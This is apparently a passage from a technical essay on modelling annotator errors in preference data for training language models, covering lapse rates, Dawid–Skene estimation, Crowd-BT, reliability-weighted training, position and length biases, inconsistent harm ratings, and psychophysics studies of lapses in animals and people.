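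Error rates of 95%, 90% and 80% would produce the same agreement, so the method only works if raters are right more often than wrong. It is also less precise than using an answer key. With 100 shared comparisons, the standard error of λ₁ is about 3.5 percentage points, compared with 2.2 points for 100 catch questions.

The assumption of independent errors is more worrying. Joglekar and colleagues found it was false in all three of their datasets (photo comparisons, image labelling and coursework grading). Workers were unanimous on some tasks and split 52 to 48 on others, so everyone made more mistakes on the same hard tasks. Their confidence intervals were still fairly reliable. In two datasets the intervals contained a worker's actual error rate at least as often as they should, and in the third they fell short only at confidence levels below 70%.

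Shared mistakes can distort the estimates much more than that. Suppose one in every ten questions is now a trick question that all three raters in the example get wrong. Their true error rates rise to 14.5%, 19% and 28%. But because they agree on every trick question, the formula gives 4.6%, 8.8% and 17.7%, slightly lower than before.

### When one rater wants something different

The main objection to using agreement for preferences is that it counts a minority view as error. For example, suppose three raters never lapse. Two have the same taste, and the third prefers shorter replies, which changes that rater's answer on 20% of comparisons. The first two agree on everything, and the third agrees with each of them 80% of the time. The formula assigns an error rate of 0 to the first two and 20% to the third, who has made no mistakes.

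Repeating comparisons can show that this rater is not answering carelessly. If the 20% were random error, the rater would change their answer on 32% of repeats and would have only a 2% chance of answering ten repeats without a change. Catch questions also help if raters with either taste should give the same answer, for example because one reply breaks off in mid-sentence. A rater with a true λ of 0.20 would have about a 1% chance of getting 20 out of 20 right. Neither check can distinguish a considered taste from a consistent misreading of the instructions. To tell them apart, the developer has to look at the disputed comparisons or ask the rater.

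Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, argues that the right check depends on why the developer consults annotators. If they stand in for the designers, their answers can fairly be tested against the designers' own. If they report on facts, agreement among them is good evidence that they have the facts right. But if they represent a population, or have the authority to decide on its behalf, there is no reason to expect agreement, and using it to validate their answers is a mistake. Coyne recommends splitting annotation into separate dimensions and treating each according to the role annotators play in it. A developer could then use agreement to estimate λ on questions about false dates, but not on questions about tone.

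Another option is to give each rater a personal reward model, as *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) does, and let a jury of these models vote on the AI system's output. Each personal model is a weighted sum of a few shared reward functions, so adding a rater means fitting only a few weights. Freedman cites earlier work in which ten comparisons were enough for this. The dissenting rater in the example would get their own reward instead of an error rate. But the fit sets β to 1 for everybody and has no lapse term. With ten comparisons, one mistaken answer is a tenth of the evidence about what that person wants, so estimating λ is more important for personal rewards than for a shared one.

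### Dawid and Skene's method

Many raters with partly overlapping questions are too much for formulas that take three people at a time. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate all the error rates together. They had medical records in mind, where observers make errors and nobody knows the patient's true response. Their method is expectation-maximisation (EM), which alternates between guessing the true answers and updating the error rates:

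1. Take the majority answer to each question as a provisional truth, and calculate each rater's error rate from it.
2. Expectation step: use these error rates to calculate, for each question, the probability that each possible answer is the true one.
3. Maximisation step: recalculate each rater's error rate, counting every answer as wrong to the extent that it probably is. Also update how common each true answer is.
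4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the numbers settle.

Suppose the three raters, with error rates of 5%, 10% and 20%, answer a question, and the first chooses A while the other two choose B. If A and B are equally likely beforehand, the probability of these answers is 0.95 × 0.10 × 0.20 = 0.019 when A is true and 0.05 × 0.90 × 0.80 = 0.036 when B is true. B is therefore correct with probability 0.036/0.055, or 65%, whereas relying on the majority vote would mean treating B as certain. In the maximisation step, the question adds 0.65 to the first rater's expected number of mistakes and 0.35 to each of the others'. If the first rater's error rate were 1%, A would be more likely, at 73%, even though the other two raters chose B.

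No round can lower the likelihood, but the procedure may settle on a local maximum instead of the best solution overall. Dawid and Skene call the procedure "slow but sure". The full method gives each rater a separate error rate for each true answer, in a table called a confusion matrix. When the two answers are left and right, these separate rates also capture lapses that favour one side.

More parameters do not always help. *Truth Inference at Scale* (2019) compared methods across many datasets and found that those based on confusion matrices were less accurate on average than majority voting. It points out that real projects usually collect five or more labels per item from screened workers, and that majority voting does well in these conditions. The more elaborate methods were useful when labels were few or poor. But preference data often have only one label per pair, so there is no majority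 to take and no agreement between raters to learn from.

### One reward, and a β and a λ for each rater

A shared reward function solves this problem, because it connects raters who never saw the same pair. It also allows for difficulty, which Dawid and Skene's error rates do not. For rater k, the comparison curve becomes

P(rater k prefers A) = λₖ + (1 − 2λₖ)σ(βₖΔr)

*Pairwise Ranking Aggregation in a Crowdsourced Setting* (Chen, Bennett and colleagues, 2013) fits a version of this called Crowd-BT, which has one λ per rater and the same β for all. Its parameter η is the chance that a rater agrees with the true preference, so η = 1 − λ. A rater with λ = 0.5 has no influence on the rewards, and the model reverses the answers of a rater with λ close to 1. Crowd-BT alternates between fitting the rewards and the error rates.

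In a simulation, 100 raters compared 400 pairs drawn from 100 objects, with ten answers per pair. The table shows the share of all object pairs that each method ordered correctly.

| Average λ of the raters | Plain Bradley–Terry | Crowd-BT, starting from λ = 0 | Crowd-BT, starting from five catch questions per rater |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 88% | 90% | 90% |
| 0.33 | 80% | 87% | 87% |
| 0.50 | 54% | 85% | 85% |
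| 0.67 | 17% | 11% | 90% |

In the last row, most answers are wrong, and Crowd-BT infers the reverse of the true ranking. This is the same ambiguity as in the agreement formula. Five catch questions per rater are enough to correct the reversal. But the simulated raters made as many mistakes on close pairs as on obvious ones, so the experiment doesn't test whether the model can separate lapses from low sensitivity.

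Chen and colleagues also had 624 people judge which of two texts was harder to read, and compared the results with known reading levels for 491 documents. At each method's best setting, Crowd-BT ordered 69.8% of pairs correctly, a model with a separate β for each rater 68.6%, and plain Bradley–Terry 68.2%. Letting λ vary between raters, as Crowd-BT does, worked slightly better than letting β vary, but neither model lets both vary.

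A program can fit both with the alternation that Dawid and Skene used. Let g be the current reward gap in favour of the option the rater chose.

1. Start every rater at β = 1 and λ = 0.05, and fit the rewards.
2. For each answer, calculate the probability that it was a guess: λₖ / [λₖ + (1 − 2λₖ)σ(βₖg)]. With the starting values this is the same 89% as under the 2017 formula for an answer that contradicts a gap of 5, but only 13% for one that contradicts a gap of 0.5 and 5% for one that agrees with a gap of 5.
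3. Average these probabilities over all of a rater's answers. The result is the new lapse probability q for that rater, and λ is half of it.
4. Refit the rewards and each β, giving every answer a weight equal to the probability that it was not a guess.
5. Rescale so that the average β is 1, which fixes the unit of reward, and return to step 2.

The comparisons determine whether the result is meaningful. The next table shows the share of wrong answers for two raters with quite different problems.

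| Reward gap | β = 0.8, λ = 0 | β = 1, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 31.0% | 29.2% |
| 2 | 16.8% | 15.7% |
| 3 | 8.3% | 9.3% |
| 4 | 3.9% | 6.6% |
| 8 | 0.2% | 5.0% |

At a gap of 2, it would take nearly 5,000 answers to tell these raters apart reliably, even if the developer knew the gap exactly. At a gap of 8, a hundred answers are enough, because the rater who lapses would make about five mistakes and the other probably none. Very close pairs are no use for estimating either parameter, because every rater's error rate on them is near 50%. For a rater with β = 1, the most informative gap for estimating β is about 2.4, where an attentive rater is wrong 8% of the time. To estimate both parameters, a developer therefore needs pairs of medium difficulty for β and very easy pairs for λ.

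Most work on language models lets only β vary. Liu, Shi and Sun describe a rater-specific β as a common way to model differences in reliability, and report extensions in which β depends on the type of question or the annotator's background. Without a λ in the model, slips on easy pairs lower the estimate of β, so the fit underrates a careless but perceptive rater on close pairs, where that rater is good. A developer can sometimes learn more from a rater with a lower β. When the true gap is 4, one answer from a rater with β = 1 carries about 13 times as much information about the size of the gap as one from a rater with β = 2, who almost never gets the pair wrong.

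### Raters with few answers

Each rater in the reading-level study gave about 20 answers, and Crowd-BT scored roughly half of the raters as perfect. Even 20 correct answers to very easy questions are compatible with a λ of 14%, so many of those perfect scores must be due to luck.

A hierarchical model corrects for this, as in psychophysics, by learning a prior from the whole group. Suppose λ follows a beta distribution across raters with parameters 2 and 38, which has a mean of 0.05. For catch questions, this prior counts as much as 40 earlier answers with 2 mistakes. A rater who gets 1 of 5 questions wrong has a raw error rate of 20%, but the estimate is (1 + 2)/(5 + 40), or 6.7%. A rater with 40 mistakes in 200 has the same raw rate but an estimate of 17.5%. The pull towards the average is stronger when raters are more alike. The same method works for β.

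Chen and colleagues use a simpler version when answers arrive one at a time. Every rater starts with the same Beta(10, 1) prior on the chance of agreeing with the truth. The developer fixes this prior in advance, and it corresponds to an average λ of 0.09.

### What happens when a program picks the pairs

Human answers are expensive, so many developers use a program to choose which pairs to send to raters. Liu, Shi and Sun give the usual measure of a comparison's value, which is proportional to σ(Δr)(1 − σ(Δr)). This factor is 0.25 for two equally good replies and 0.0066 for a reward gap of 5. For the same difference in features, the close pair therefore scores 38 times as high, and a program that follows this rule will hardly ever choose the easy pair.

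Like the original Psi method in psychophysics, such a rule leaves out the easy comparisons that would reveal lapses, so a joint fit's estimate of each rater's lapse rate λ depends mostly on the prior.

Chen and colleagues found a related problem with their program, which picks the rater as well as the pair. It scores each possible question by how much the answer would reveal about the two objects, plus γ times how much it would reveal about the rater. When γ was 0, so that the program ignored what it could learn about raters, accuracy rose quickly at first but later declined because too many pairs went to bad raters. In simulations with an average λ of 0.33 and a prior based on five catch questions, average accuracy over the whole run was 75% with γ = 0 and 81% with γ = 5. With γ = 30, the program wasted the early questions on testing raters. Chen and colleagues suggest a γ between 5 and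 10, or a high γ that falls as the budget runs down.

A cruder remedy is to reserve a fixed share of questions for easy pairs. If an annotator labels 1,000 comparisons a week, 50 easy pairs would take up 5% of the work. Answering all 100 correctly over two weeks would put an upper limit of 3% on λ.

### Using estimated reliability to train a language model

Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, use rater estimates in training. Their method, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO), runs Dawid and Skene's procedure on datasets with several answers per pair, where each answer is A, B or a tie. A rater's reliability is their chance of giving the right answer, averaged over the three possible true answers. RGPO then drops pairs that it classifies as ties, and gives more weight in training to pairs on which reliable raters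 agree. The weighting is mild, since a pair on which five equally reliable raters split 3 to 2 still gets 58% of the weight of a unanimous one.

Huang and colleagues tested RGPO on 10,461 pairs from MultiPref, labelled by 227 identified annotators, and on 11,824 pairs from HelpSteer2, which does not identify its annotators. They combined RGPO with DPO and two related methods, SimPO and IPO, and trained two language models, Llama-3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. The figures below are win rates against GPT-4 Turbo on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2, corrected for reply length. Before this training, the rates were 30.3% for Llama and 49.1% for Qwen.

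| Data | Method | Llama, majority labels | Llama, RGPO | Qwen, majority labels | Qwen, RGPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | DPO | 35.6% | 38.3% | 50.8% | 52.0% |
| | SimPO | 60.5% | 63.3% | 73.1% | 80.1% |
| | IPO | 42.0% | 42.9% | 54.6% | 55.8% |
| HelpSteer2 | DPO | 28.8% | 31.8% | 44.3% | 46.4% |
| | SimPO | 28.6% | 40.3% | 31.0% | 38.5% |
| | IPO | 38.7% | 38.8% | 47.6% | 48.2% |

When two further measures are included, RGPO raised 32 of 36 scores and lowered 4. Fifteen of the gains were statistically significant, ten of them with SimPO. On HelpSteer2, plain SimPO left both models worse than before training, and on some measures RGPO recovered only part of the loss. For example, Llama's win rate on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult requests, was 36.9% before training, 6.1% with SimPO alone and 26.1% with RGPO.

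RGPO's gains may come partly from training on fewer disputed pairs, and not only from estimating each rater's reliability. It classed 29% of MultiPref pairs as ties, compared with 12% under a simple vote, which left fewer disputed pairs in the training data. Removing the pairs that annotators said they were least confident about gave a smaller improvement, to 36.1% for Llama with DPO, but low confidence is not the same as disagreement. A closer comparison would drop the same number of pairs as RGPO, choosing those with the most evenly split votes, without estimating anyone's reliability.

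The results on HelpSteer2 strengthen this doubt. Huang and colleagues had no rater identities for this dataset, so they treated each answer's position in the list, from first to sixth, as if it were a person. The estimated reliability of these positions ranged from 0.48 to 0.70, and replies were scored more generously at some positions than at others. The positions are evidently not interchangeable, but this doesn't show that each one corresponds to one person. RGPO helped on this dataset too, and it is hard to attribute that to identifying careless raters.

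On MultiPref, where the identities are real, the average reliability was 0.65. As with the Cleanlab figures, this does not mean a λ of 0.35, and here confusion between ties and slight preferences also counts as error. The estimates seem to penalise annotators who happen to get ambiguous comparisons, although Huang and colleagues write otherwise. When the votes on a pair split evenly, the method gives each answer about even odds, so everyone who answered is counted as making about half a mistake. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that the lowest scores, below 0.4, belong mainly to annotators with very few answers. A prior learned from the group would have pulled those scores towards the average.

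### What a rater is in a position to know

Some mistakes depend on what the rater can check. If reply A is 3 better than reply B on factual accuracy and 1 worse on style, the true gap is 2 in favour of A. A rater with β = 1 who cannot check the facts sees only the style difference and picks B 73% of the time. This rater is attentive and does well on catch questions about style. Estimating a β and a λ for the rater would not help, because the same person may be reliable when the facts are familiar.

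*Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback*, a 2024 workshop paper, adjusts the Bradley–Terry model to account for how well an annotator's answer is likely to match what they actually value, given their knowledge and judgement. In a test where annotators were likely to be unreliable, the resulting preference models gave more weight to factual accuracy than those trained with existing methods. In the example, the model would learn little about the value of accuracy from raters who can't check it, and more from those who can.

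If most raters miss the same false claim, any method based on agreement will mark down the rater who looked it up, so the developer needs another way to learn which raters can check which claims. Catch questions with errors that take some knowledge to spot would identify such a rater, as long as the developer scores them separately from the obvious questions that measure λ.

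## Rater errors that are not random

Even a separate λ for each rater can describe lapses poorly, because lapses may favour one answer or come in runs. The lapse model treats each lapse as an independent coin toss. Coin tosses pull the better option's expected share of votes towards 50% but never below it, so over many answers that option still gets more votes. Lapses that favour the worse option can push this share below 50% and make the worse option look better.

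### A rater who defaults to the left

Suppose a rater with β = 1 loses attention on 10% of comparisons and then always picks the reply on the left. If Δr is the left reply's true advantage,

P(left) = 0.9σ(Δr) + 0.10

This curve runs from 10% to 100%, rather than from 5% to 95% as it would with random guessing. The next table shows the advantage a developer would infer from many such answers, first with the plain Bradley–Terry model and then with the usual correction for λ = 0.05.

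| True advantage of the left reply | Rater picks left | Inferred, λ = 0 | Inferred, λ = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4 | 11.6% | −2.03 | −2.53 |
| −2 | 20.7% | −1.34 | −1.55 |
| 0 | 55.0% | 0.20 | 0.22 |
| 2 | 89.3% | 2.12 | 2.69 |
| 4 | 98.4% | 4.11 | no limit |

A left reply that is worse by up to 0.22 still wins most of the votes. Changing the lapse rate λ doesn't correct this, because the curve with lapses always passes through 50% at a gap of zero. A higher λ only increases the advantage that the model infers for the left reply.

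If a rater picks the left option 10% of the time regardless of quality, shuffling the sides corrects for this bias. The chance of choosing A is 0.9σ(Δr) + 0.10 when A is on the left and 0.9σ(Δr) when it is on the right. If A appears on each side half the time, the average is 0.9σ(Δr) + 0.05. This is the constant-λ formula with λ = 0.05, so the usual correction works even though the rater's lapses always favour the left.

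Shuffling doesn't help if inattentive raters default to a feature of the reply itself, such as its length. Suppose the rater picks the longer reply whenever attention fails. The table still applies, with "longer" in place of "left". If every pair has a quality gap of 2 and length is unrelated to quality, the longer reply appears better by 2.12 when it is better and worse by 1.34 when it is worse. A reward model that adds up quality and length can reproduce both numbers by giving 1.73 to quality and 0.39 to length. With a quality gap of 4, it gives 3.07 to quality and 1.04 to length. The false reward for length grows as the comparisons get easier, and further training would push the language model towards longer replies.

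The remedy is to give the curve separate limits:

P(left) = a + (1 − a − b)σ(βΔr)

Here a is the chance of lapsing to the left and b the chance of lapsing to the right, so this rater has a = 0.10 and b = 0. For a rater who defaults to the longer response, a is instead the chance of lapsing to the longer one. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana (2012), in *Correction to “Reminder and 2AFC tasks provide similar estimates”*, give practical reasons for unequal limits in psychophysics, such as a layout of response keys that may make one slip of the finger more common than the opposite slip. They also show that unequal lapses can move the observed 50% point even when the observer's perception has not changed.

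A habit that affects only close calls needs a different term, a constant s inside the curve, as in σ(βΔr + s). Catch questions can distinguish this habit from one-sided lapses if the developer records which side the better reply is on. Suppose there are 100 very easy questions, half with the better reply on each side. A rater who lapses on 10% of questions, and always picks the left reply when lapsing, will make about five mistakes when the better reply is on the right and none when it is on the left. A rater whose habit affects only close calls will make almost no mistakes on either side.

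Methods for comparison data can account for raters who favour the left or right option. Davidson and Beaver's extension of the Bradley–Terry model does this for close calls, and Dawid and Skene's confusion matrices do it for lapses. But when Huang and colleagues used such matrices to train language models, they averaged each one into a single reliability score, which hides whether errors favour one side.

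### Inconsistent ratings in PRISM and PluriHarms

In *Position*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that annotators' errors are systematic and that many answers reflect no preference. They examine ratings, not comparisons, from two public datasets. In PRISM, people rated chatbot replies on a 100-point scale. In PluriHarms, 100 annotators rated from 0 to 100 how harmful it would be to answer a prompt.

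They first looked for pairs of similar prompts that the same person had rated, and counted a pair as inconsistent if the scores differed by at least 15 points. In PRISM, 136 of 683 pairs (20%) were inconsistent, and in PluriHarms, 240 of 673 (36%) were. In a check on 43,933 PRISM pairs with the same similarity threshold, 55% were inconsistent.

Some of this inconsistency may be legitimate. Only 65 of the 136 inconsistent pairs in PRISM had identical replies, and people may well score different replies differently. In 44 cases the prompt, the reply and the model that wrote it were identical, yet the scores differed by 35 points on average. One annotator rated the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. These cases show that large reversals happen, but not how often, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for being inconsistent.

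Nobody rated the same prompt twice in PluriHarms, so the paper compared prompts that make nearly the same request in different words. It judged three pairs to be equivalent.

| Subject of the two prompts | Average rating of each wording | Annotators whose ratings differ by more than 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Education of Goldman Sachs executives | 6.2 and 6.2 | 5.0% |
| Finding weaknesses in an app | 48.2 and 49.3 | 22.2% |
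| Overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems | 79.6 and 64.7 | 24.2% |

Errors without a direction would look like the second row, where more than a fifth of the annotators gave the two prompts about apps very different scores, but the differences went both ways and nearly cancelled. In the third row, one wording scored 15 points higher on average. One annotator who saw both reactor prompts rated one at 100 and the other at 0. However, the prompts may not be fully equivalent. The higher-rated one asks how to raise reactivity quickly while ignoring alarms, which sounds more like sabotage than the other's request to maximise power output.

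### What the filter removed

The paper's best-known figures come from another measure, the inconsistency ratio. Three language models sorted the PluriHarms prompts into themes such as privacy and self-harm. For each annotator and each theme with at least five rated prompts, Ghafouri and colleagues calculated

inconsistency ratio = variance of the ratings within the theme / average variance in random sets of that annotator's ratings

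They took a ratio near 1, where an annotator's scores vary as much within a theme as across all themes, as a sign of weak or absent preferences. They split the annotators at the median ratio and treated those above it as the inconsistent group to filter out.

According to the abstract, filtering out inconsistent annotators flips the majority's harm classification for 18.6% of prompts and shifts mean ratings by over 13 points. In the results section, however, the second figure is the difference between two groups, with the consistent half of annotators rating prompts 13.2 points higher on average than the inconsistent half. If both halves gave the same number of ratings, removing the inconsistent half would raise the overall mean by 6.6 points.

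It is also unclear how the 18.6% was calculated. In a simulation, Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew panels of five annotators and classified a prompt as harmful if most of the panel rated it above 50. Panels of consistent annotators reached a different verdict from panels drawn from everyone on 17 prompts, and panels of inconsistent annotators did so on 11. The 18.6% could be 17 out of about 91 prompts, or the combined 28 out of about 150. If it is the latter, keeping only consistent annotators changed only about 11% of the verdicts. Removing a random half of the annotators would show how many verdicts change just because the pool is smaller and different.

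The removed ratings may not have been noise. Suppose a theme contains three harmless questions about weapons and two requests for instructions. A discriminating annotator rates the questions at 10 and the requests at 90, for an average of 42. A stricter one rates all five at 90. If the discriminating annotator's ratings are similarly mixed in every theme, their ratio is about 1, while the strict annotator's ratio for this theme is 0. The filter would remove the annotator who judged each prompt separately, and the average harm rating would rise.

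This could produce at least part of the correlation of −0.65 that Ghafouri and colleagues found between the inconsistency ratio and the average harm rating. They take it as evidence that unstable judgements lean towards permissiveness, but it could equally mean that permissive people make finer distinctions within a theme. Asking the annotators to rate the same prompts again would help to decide between these explanations. If the permissive annotators gave the same low scores again, their ratings would reflect their views about harm rather than noise.

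Filtering therefore gives less weight to people who consider fewer prompts harmful, and we can't tell from a shift in the average whether they were wrong. It probably doesn't exclude any one demographic group, since age, politics, religion and other traits explained almost none of the differences in inconsistency. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still an open question whether this kind of filtering or weighting would improve a reward model.

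The 13-point gap would largely disappear in comparisons. If one annotator rates two prompts at 70 and 50 and a more permissive one rates them at 57 and 37, both would pick the first as more harmful. The only differences that would remain are those that depend on the option, such as a reaction to alarming words or a habit of choosing the longer reply. Ratings also don't reliably predict choices. Ghafouri and colleagues cite 1971 experiments by Lichtenstein and Slovic in which people chose one option over another but put a higher number on the one they had rejected.

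### Absent, constructed and genuine preferences

Behind these measurements is an older finding from opinion research. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who answered the same survey question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply this to annotation and distinguish answers by what lies behind them:

- A non-attitude is an answer from somebody who has no preference but has to say something. They put 25 of the 44 repeated PRISM ratings in this group, including the greeting.
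- A constructed preference forms during the task and depends on what the person happens to notice. One annotator scored a neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model at 87 and later at 54, perhaps because it seemed balanced the first time and evasive the second. They counted 14 such cases.
- A measurement artefact comes from the task, for instance when an annotator doesn't read the reply. One chatbot merely repeated the user's question, and the same person scored this at 47 and at 1. There were four of these.
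- A genuine preference is stable across time and wording, though it may be weakly formed. They found one weakly formed case.

The proportions depend heavily on the researchers' judgement. They called an answer a non-attitude when they could not think of a plausible preference about the content, so it is unsurprising that all 18 inconsistent ratings of greetings and similar small talk ended up in that group. A score may also depend on other replies the rater had just seen.

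An absent preference need not do harm when learning from comparisons. If annotators have no view on two greetings and choose at random, the Bradley–Terry model gives a reward gap of zero, which is correct. Harm arises if they instead follow a rule such as picking the longer one. With constructed preferences, an annotator may choose A in 75% of contexts, and Bradley–Terry then gives a gap of 1.1. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that training on this can be reasonable if the annotator is weighing real considerations differently each time. It is not reasonable if the choice depends on the wording of the instructions or the order of the replies, because a reward model should not learn either.

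They propose four checks. The developer can repeat an item later, reword it without changing its meaning, swap the order of the two replies, or ask about several items that involve the same value. Answers that change over time suggest non-attitudes, answers that change with wording suggest constructed preferences, and answers that change with order suggest carelessness. In the cheapest version, 5% to 8% of an annotator's items are repeats, each separated from the original by at least 20 other items. Repeating 5% of 10,000 annotations at 50 cents each would add $250. They consider 15 to 20 repeats per annotator enough for a reliable estimate. That seems optimistic for λ, since 20 repeats of easy comparisons with no changed answers are still compatible with a λ of 7.5%.

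For annotators who consistently misread a criterion, which repeats cannot reveal, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend interviews and statistical comparisons between groups of annotators.

They also consider the objection that a richer noise model could account for all of this. They reply that different kinds of answer need different treatment, such as excluding one kind and rewording the question for another. That is a good argument against a single λ, but a weaker one against a model with terms for wording and order, which could estimate those effects and remove them from the reward.

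### Lapses as exploration

Psychophysicists, who know the right answer in their experiments, have also questioned whether lapses are coin tosses. *Lapses in perceptual decisions reflect exploration* (2021) argues that animals sometimes choose the less promising option in order to learn about it. Seventeen rats heard clicks, saw flashes, or both, and had to judge whether the rate was above or below 12.5 per second. They answered by going to a left or right port, and a correct choice earned a drop of water. Over 347,537 trials, the lapse probability q averaged 0.21 with clicks alone, 0.17 with flashes alone and 0.06 with both.

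Lapses seemed to increase with the rats' uncertainty, as a theory of exploration predicts. To test whether rats lapsed less on trials with both signals simply because clicks and flashes together are harder to ignore, the researchers added trials in which the clicks were informative but the flashes always came at 12 per second, a rate that gave the rats almost no help. These trials were just as noticeable as the others with both signals, yet the rats lapsed more often on them.

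The researchers then changed the reward at the right port only. A larger reward reduced lapses on trials where right was correct, and a smaller reward increased them. Neither change affected lapses on trials where left was correct. If inattentive rats were guessing, and chose the right port more often when its reward was larger, they should have made fewer mistakes when right was correct and more when left was correct, so both limits of the curve should have moved. The rats were not just clumsy, since they went to the correct port about 99% of the time when a light showed them where the water was.

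Each of these reward tests used only three to five rats, so it is hard to be sure that the other limit did not move at all. *Tonic exploration governs both flexibility and lapses* provides some support from monkeys, reporting that the latest reward tended to influence the next choice more in sessions with more lapses (a correlation of 0.44 over 147 sessions). If tiredness or boredom had caused the lapses, the animals should have learned less in those sessions.

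This implies a model with separate upper and lower limits, which may also differ between types of comparison. It is unclear how much human raters explore. Most get no reward for an individual answer, so they have little to learn from a deliberately odd choice. But a rater who receives feedback or a bonus on catch questions has a reason to test what the developer will accept, especially in the first few hours.

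### Lapses that come in spells

Ashwood, Roy and colleagues (2022), in *Mice alternate between discrete strategies during perceptual decision-making*, dispute another assumption of the lapse model, that each lapse is independent of the last. Thirty-seven mice turned a wheel to report whether a striped pattern was on the left or right of a screen, for a reward of water. Ashwood and colleagues fitted a hidden Markov model, in which the animal is always in one of a few unobserved states. Each state has its own choice curve, and after every trial the animal stays in its state or moves to another with fixed probabilities. The usual lapse model is the special case with two states in which the chance of lapsing does not depend on whether the animal has just lapsed.

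A model with three states described the mice's behaviour well. In the engaged state they followed the pattern closely, and in the two biased states they mostly turned the wheel left or mostly right. A typical engaged spell lasted 24 trials and a typical biased spell 12 or 13. If lapses were independent and occurred on 20% of trials, the average run of lapses would last 1.25 trials. One mouse was right on 80% of trials overall, 90% while engaged and about 60% otherwise. The three-state model predicted new choices better than the usual lapse model for all 37 mice, by 2.8 percentage points on average.

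Ashwood and colleagues show that a model with lasting states can produce the same overall psychometric function as one with independent lapses, so only the order of the answers distinguishes them. Response times, which the model did not use, also differed between engaged and biased periods in every mouse. *Decision-making dynamics are predicted by arousal and uninstructed movements* (2024) likewise found that mice switch between several states in both hearing and visual tasks.

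The evidence on people is weaker. Ashwood and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which 27 people judged which of two clouds of dots moved more coherently. Lasting states explained the choices of 24 people better than independent lapses did, with a median of six switches between states per session. But people paid reasonable attention in both states, and the states differed only in which answer people favoured. *Sensory processing in humans and mice fluctuates between external and internal modes* reports higher lapse rates in people during their "internal" periods, when they rely more on what they perceived before than on the current stimulus.

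If raters lose attention in spells, a developer can use one mistake to judge the answers around it. Suppose a rater is inattentive 10% of the time, in spells that last 12 comparisons on average, and misses a catch question that no attentive person would miss. The chance that the rater is inattentive is then 92% on the next comparison, 65% on the fifth and 23% on the 20th. If lapses were independent, it would be 10% on every comparison.

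The choice of lapse model affects how much a surprising answer should count. If the next answer contradicts a predicted gap of 2, an independent-lapse model gives a 32% chance that it was a guess, and the hidden-state model gives 98%. The answer therefore keeps about two thirds of its weight under the first model and almost none under the second. A developer could discard the answers from a bad quarter of an hour and keep the rest of the rater's work, which seems better than dismissing every rater who misses three catch questions.

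Spells also do more harm than scattered lapses when raters see related comparisons together. If one spell covers all of a rater's comparisons about medical advice, those answers add only noise to the reward for medical advice, while other topics are unaffected. Randomizing the order of comparisons spreads the lapses evenly across topics, which brings the data closer to a constant λ.

In both Christiano and colleagues' formula and Crowd-BT, lapses are independent from one answer to the next. The basic version of Liu, Wang and colleagues' repeated-question test comes closer to modelling a lasting state, because attention stays the same between the two showings of a question. A full hidden-state model would need each rater's answers in the order they gave them, and could be fitted with expectation-maximisation, the method Ashwood and colleagues used.

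### The influence of earlier answers

Some apparent lapses may come from attentive observers whose last few answers influence the next one. Gupta, DePasquale and colleagues (2024), in *Trial-history biases in evidence accumulation can give rise to apparent lapses*, studied 152 rats that heard clicks on both sides and had to choose the side with more. In their model, a rat adds up evidence until it reaches a limit on one side or the other, and earlier choices and rewards determine where the count starts. If the count starts close to the left limit, it sometimes reaches that limit first even when the evidence for the right is strong. Accuracy averaged over many starting points therefore appears to level off below 100% as the evidence gets stronger, although the modelled rat never ignores the clicks.

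On average, 17% of the rats' lapses varied with the preceding trial, so most lapses need another explanation. *Attentional switching in larval zebrafish* also argues against a purely history-based account, because the fish's accuracy at times fell to chance. This suggests that they had stopped responding to the stimulus.

The most detailed figures for people come from *Quantifying the effect of intertrial dependence on perceptual decisions* (Fründ, Wichmann and Macke, 2014), which reanalysed 187,051 trials by 22 people in four experiments on sight and hearing. All the data looked clean by the usual standards. A model that let the previous seven stimuli and answers shift the psychometric curve to one side fitted significantly better than one without history for 19 of the 22 people. On difficult trials, history accounted for an average of 13.7% of the variation in the quantity that drives the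 model's choices, and for 48% in one person. On easy trials, the average was 1.4%. People's habits also depended on the experiment. Those who got no feedback on individual answers tended to alternate their answers, while many who did get feedback changed their behaviour mainly after mistakes.

Despite this, ignoring history changed the estimated thresholds by only about 3%, because shifts to the left and to the right nearly cancel. Fründ and colleagues calculate that a shift with a standard deviation of s lowers the curve's slope by a fraction of roughly πs²/16, or about 5% when s is half a unit. Allowing for history also reduced the error rate on the easiest stimuli by only 0.2 percentage points, with a standard error of the same size. Earlier answers therefore don't seem to explain lapses in these people, though they may in rats.

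*Choice history biases subsequent evidence accumulation* (2019) adds that ignoring such effects makes decisions look noisier than they are. In reward learning this would appear as a lower β. A developer who keeps the order of the answers and the side of each reply can add a term for the previous answer to the side-bias term:

P(left) = σ(βΔr + s + h × previous answer)

The previous answer counts as +1 for left and −1 for right, so a positive h means the rater tends to choose the same side again. If developers shuffle the sides and the effect is as small as in these experiments, leaving h out will do little harm. An inattentive rater's preference for longer replies is a more serious problem, because neither shuffling nor more data removes it.
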